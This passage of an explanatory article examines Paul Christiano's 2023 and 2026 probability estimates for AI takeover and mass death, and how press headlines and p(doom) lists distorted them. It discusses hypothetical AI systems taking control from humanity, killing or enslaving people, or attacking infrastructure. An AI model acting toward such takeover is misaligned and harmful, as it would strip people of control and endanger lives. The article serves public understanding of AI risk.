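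The evidence for that is weak, though. The 71 percent depends on an assumed 70 percent, and rushing isn't the same as making no effort. In 2023 he put the chance of an eventual takeover at 80 to 90 percent if people never made an effort, which is compatible with his September remark that he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment. The plan hasn't changed much, either. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. In 2023 he also hoped for a lot of help from AI, but he expected more time to use it.

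### How much depends on slowing down

In 2026 Christiano put the risk over three years at about 50 percent on the fastest path and 15 percent all things considered. In 2023 he gave the same two numbers for takeover by human-built systems, 50 percent without prevention efforts and 15 percent with them. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two 2026 figures come from different months and cover a different period from the 2023 ones. Still, in both years he expected people to prevent about 7 in 10 of the takeovers that would otherwise happen.

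By 2026 he thought much of that prevention would have to come from slowing down, and he doubted that people were ready to do it. He said in Toronto that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He saw a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it, but he said "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough". He therefore wanted developers to slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they had the means to slow down later.

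Weak security is one reason a safety pause might fail. If a company paused, a rival country could steal its model, or the methods for building it, and carry on. Christiano told Patel that very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Constantin reports that Christiano thought fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Until then he wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms, though he admitted that few people shared this view. According to Gibbs, Christiano said that one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome is for the technology to reach an adversary before the United States concludes that further development is unsafe.

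The 15 percent estimate already accounts for the chance that all this goes wrong and for a substantial chance that governments or companies slow down in time. Someone who agrees with Christiano about the technology but expects nobody to slow down would therefore have an estimate much closer to 50 percent.

### Deaths and the 46 percent

The closest Christiano came in 2026 to giving a new figure for mass death was his remark in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. For an AI accident to be more likely than cancer, a typical listener would need a more than about 20 percent chance of dying in one, because cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, which is also 20 percent.

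That is well above the 11 percent he gave in 2023 for most people dying because of a takeover. But the remark covers a listener's whole remaining life, while the 11 percent covers only the ten years after powerful AI is built. The threshold also depends on how we sort causes of death. If each kind of cancer and heart disease counts separately, about 10 percent could be enough. He probably hadn't done this calculation, so the remark is at most a hint that he now expects more deaths.

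Christiano's 46 percent estimate of an irreversibly bad future has no 2026 counterpart. The September statement and the published accounts of the lectures and interview are about losing control of AI. They do not repeat or update the 46 percent, and they do not update the 24 points of it that covered war, dystopia and other non-takeover harms. If his takeover figure were now 30 percent, as in the illustration with even odds, and the other dangers were as likely as before in futures without a takeover, the total would be about 52 percent. This is only arithmetic on his old guesses, and the latest total Christiano himself has endorsed is from April 2023.

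## How the figures have been quoted

In May 2023, three news headlines put Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI "doom" at 50 percent, and one widely read list still gives that figure for him. It comes from a podcast episode released three days before his April post, not from the post itself. The post's figures of 22, 20 and 46 percent were already online when the journalists wrote, but none of them mentioned them.

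### The Bankless podcast

Bankless, a show about cryptocurrency, released *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* on 24 April 2023. Its hosts had earlier interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told them it was almost certainly too late to solve alignment. The hosts asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was.

The fullest press account of Christiano's answer is Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023). He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, "[with] many [or] most humans dead". He expected a less abrupt change than Yudkowsky did, with about a year of accelerating progress after AI becomes a big deal. On that view, he said, "a lot of things may feel like AI problems" because they happen so soon after people build AI. "Overall, maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance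 of doom," he said, "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level."

| Podcast remark | Outcome | Time window | Condition | Closest figure in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | AI takeover with many or most people dead | None given | None given | 11% for most people dying because of a takeover, or 22% for any takeover |
| About 50/50 | "Doom", undefined | Shortly after human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI | 46% for an irreversibly bad future |

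The last column is a reconstruction, since Christiano never matched the two sets of numbers himself. The 50/50 remark is the easier one to match, because 46 percent is close to even odds and his comment about things that feel like AI problems resembles his reason in the post for counting wars and other disasters.

The 10 to 20 percent is harder to match to a figure in the post because journalists added the words in brackets. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023), in Fortune, printed the same remark as "[with] many, most humans dead". Christiano apparently said "takeover" and then something about deaths, and editors added the words connecting them. If he meant only takeovers that kill many people, the matching figure in the post is 11 percent, close to the bottom of his range; if he meant takeover in general, it is 22 percent, close to the top.

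### Press reports in May 2023

Business Insider printed both remarks and the explanation between them, under a headline with a flat 50 percent. Other outlets kept less.

Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, left out the 10 to 20 percent figure and wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". Cuthbertson kept the condition that AI first reaches human level. But readers who take "doom" to mean destruction will infer a risk of death more than twice as high as the one in Christiano's post, where 20 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people die.

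TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* also had 50 percent in its headline. Its text gave both figures but described the 10 to 20 percent as the chance of a takeover "eventually", a word Christiano didn't use in his remark. That word makes the danger sound remote, whereas he put almost all of the takeover probability within ten years of powerful AI.

Bove used the 10 to 20 percent in the headline. The text runs the two remarks together in reverse order, so the deadly takeover seems to be part of the 50-50 doom. The post's figures fit together in roughly that way, since the 46 percent includes takeover deaths, but the article leaves out the explanation, so readers can't tell what else the doom includes. Bove also wrote that the calamity could come "in the near future". Christiano had tied it to the arrival of human-level AI, and he gave no date for that in the quoted remarks.

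*Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, by Al-Sibai, used the top of the range in its headline but gave the full range in the text. It also put the even odds after AI passes "the human sentience threshold". Sentience is the capacity to feel, but Christiano had been talking about what AI systems can do.

Bankless itself simplified the answer. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman gave subscribers only the 10 to 20 percent figure, which he described as the chance of misalignment leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race". That wording could include a takeover that kills nobody. The episode's chapter list, reproduced in *Interview with Paul Christiano*, titles the exchange "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI", which would exclude such a takeover.

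Almost all the numbers in these stories are accurate. The mistakes are in the descriptions of what the numbers refer to, which is why Christiano devotes so much of his post to definitions.

### Lists with one number per person

Lists of p(doom) values give one number per person, so their compilers have to choose among Christiano's. One widely read table, in an online encyclopedia, lists him at 50 percent, citing Cuthbertson's article. An older copy of the table gives the 50 percent without a note, but the current one has a note with rough figures from the post: about 50 percent for an irreversibly bad future and about 20 percent each for takeover and "human extinction". Rounding 46 to 50 is harmless for a guess this imprecise. Changing "most humans die" to extinction matters more, because humanity could recover from losing most of its people.

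The notes on other people's entries show how little the figures have in common. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is in the same column at more than 10 percent, but his figure is for human extinction within a decade. The column therefore makes Christiano seem up to five times as worried as Hubinger. Christiano's most comparable figure is the 20 percent for mass death, which is at most about twice Hubinger's and assumes that someone builds powerful AI.

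PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, ranks people by their estimates in its *List of p(doom) values*, alongside comparisons such as a gunshot wound to the chest. An earlier version placed Christiano between Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, and Elon Musk, with a note that cumulative risks go to 50 percent at human-level AI. The later version omits the note and lists him above nine entries that used to rank higher than he did, including Musk, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio.

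Christiano's rank could have changed without a change in his views. His old position roughly matches the 10 to 20 percent figure, and his new one the 50 percent figure. PauseAI explains that p(doom) most often refers to AI taking over from humanity. The right figure for that meaning is 22 percent, which would put him much nearer his old position. PauseAI also warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

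Christiano gave these figures a year before he was appointed to a US government job at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and for most of them he claimed no special expertise. Lists of such estimates have since put his new title beside the old numbers, so a reader could easily conclude that a US official had arrived at them by testing advanced models for the government.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same mismatch of title and date but is otherwise much more careful. It quotes the 20 and 46 percent in Christiano's own words, including the ten-year window and the definition of powerful AI.

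The book gives the 46 percent figure but leaves out the 22 percent for takeover. More than half of the 46 points involve no takeover, but readers are likely to assume that all of them do, because the book is about superintelligence killing everyone.

A footnote on the page criticizes the habit of giving a single p(doom). A person might give a high number because they think catastrophe can't be prevented, or because they think people could prevent it but won't. Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at 50 percent without prevention efforts and 15 percent with them, and a one-column list can't show both.

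### Near-term extinction, given doom

One reader used the post's figures to ask how likely it is that everyone dies soon if AI ruins humanity's future. The reader was responding to an August 2025 appearance by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on the podcast *Doom Debates*. Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12 percent and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. Humanity would therefore be extinct by 2050 in at least three-quarters of the futures he counted as doom. The reader thought that share was much too high and cited Christiano as someone who disagreed.

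| Person | Extinction by 2050 | Doom | Extinction by 2050, given doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | At least 9% | About 12% | At least 75% |
| Christiano, as the reader interpreted him | Below 20% | 46% | Below 43% |
| The reader | 10% | 60% | 17% |

For Christiano, the reader took "doom" to mean an irreversibly bad future, then divided his 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years by his 46 percent chance of such a future. This is valid because Christiano counted every case of mass death within ten years toward the 46 percent. The result, about 43 percent, is the chance that most people die within ten years, given an irreversibly bad future. The probability of extinction should be lower, since it requires everyone to die.

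The reader also guessed that fewer than 70 percent of the mass-death cases would end in extinction, which brings the figure down to about 30 percent. This step is shakier, because Christiano wrote that for deaths without a takeover, he had treated the chance of most people dying and the chance of extinction as very similar. If all 9 points of non-takeover deaths are extinctions, and extinctions make up 70 percent of the 20 points overall, then only 5 of the 11 points of takeover deaths are extinctions. That is possible, but nothing in the post supports it.

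The difference between Christiano's ten-year period and the 2050 deadline could make the estimate too high or too low. Deaths within his ten years might come after 2050, which the reader gave as a reason to go even lower. But if powerful AI arrives in 2030, people could also die in 2045, which is before the deadline but outside the ten years that the 20 percent covers. So 43 percent isn't a strict ceiling on extinction by 2050.

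The contrast with Buterin still holds after this correction. To reach 75 percent, about 34 or 35 of Christiano's 46 percentage points would have to represent extinction by 2050. Even if all 20 points for mass death did, more than half of the other 26 would have to as well.

Buterin's ratio also depends on all of his 9 percent for extinction falling within his 12 percent for AI doom. If some of the 9 percent was for extinction from causes he wouldn't count as AI doom, the ratio would be lower. The reader suspected that on reflection Buterin would keep the 9 percent and raise the 12. If he did so and accepted Christiano's 43 percent as the ratio, his p(doom) would be about 21 percent.

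This is a good use of the post because the reader quoted the definitions in full, showed the division, labeled the guess about extinction as a guess, and posted the result where others could correct it. It also shows that one person can have a higher p(doom) than another and still think doom is much less likely to mean quick extinction.

### Headlines in 2026

Christiano's 2026 remarks came with more conditions than his podcast remarks in 2023, and many of them disappeared in the same way.

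| Report | Its wording | What Christiano said |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin, headline | Takeover risk next year is "about 10%" | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| EconoTimes | "a 10% chance" within one year | Same remark |
| Wells, subtitle | AI "will probably kill most of us" | For most people in the room, an AI accident is the most likely cause of death |
| Wilkins, opening | A coin toss "over the next year or so" | A coin flip over three years, if development is as fast as possible |
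| Wilkins | AI accidents become the likeliest cause of death "in a matter of months" | The remark about people in the room, with no date |

Christiano was only choosing between 10 percent and 1 percent, but "about 10%" in the headline makes it look as if he had more than doubled his September figure of 4 percent. Constantin printed the full remark in the article, so only people who stopped at the headline would miss this. EconoTimes did better with the coin flip, keeping its condition in the headline.

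The subtitle of Wells's article overstates the remark about causes of death, because the most likely cause can still be improbable. If a listener had a 25 percent chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20 percent chance of dying of cancer and a smaller chance of dying of any other single cause, AI would be the most likely cause, but the listener would still have a 75 percent chance of dying of something else.

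Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" odds that within a year AI misalignment stops people from living normally, "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". This quotation isn't reliable enough to use without checking it against the recording. In Wilkins's version, a comment that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses comes next. Wells also quotes the words "remains exceptionally high", but puts them after the coin flip and Christiano's hope that governments will slow AI down, without the 20 percent estimate in between.

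Even if the quotation is exact, it doesn't give a 20 percent chance of being dead or enslaved, because the collateral damage could include, for example, a long power failure after an AI system attacks the grid. Its similarity to Christiano's 2023 figure of 20 percent for mass death therefore doesn't show that his view hadn't changed.

Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". Patel kept that condition in his summary of the interview, but an online encyclopedia's biography of Christiano now gives this figure, too, without its condition. Patel also described the superintelligence as "powerful enough to overthrow the government". This describes what such a system could do, and the chance that one actually does so is lower.

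Some coverage gave no numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Christiano's warning about building superintelligence without better alignment, including its opening "if". The headline that Ammon News reprinted called him a "prominent AI doomer". In 2023, Business Insider and Al-Sibai had called Yudkowsky a "doomer" and presented Christiano as the less extreme of the two. Both men now carry the label, although Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain and Christiano's 2023 figures left a 54 percent chance of avoiding every outcome he listed.

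### A short version that is accurate

A writer with room for one sentence can leave out most of the post's breakdown. The year has to stay, because Christiano has given other figures since. So do the ten-year window and the kind of AI that starts it. "Doom" is best avoided, since so many readers take it to mean death, and the takeover share is worth including because people otherwise assume it is the whole figure. That leaves something like this:

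In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that there was a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI that could make human labor obsolete. That figure included a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover.
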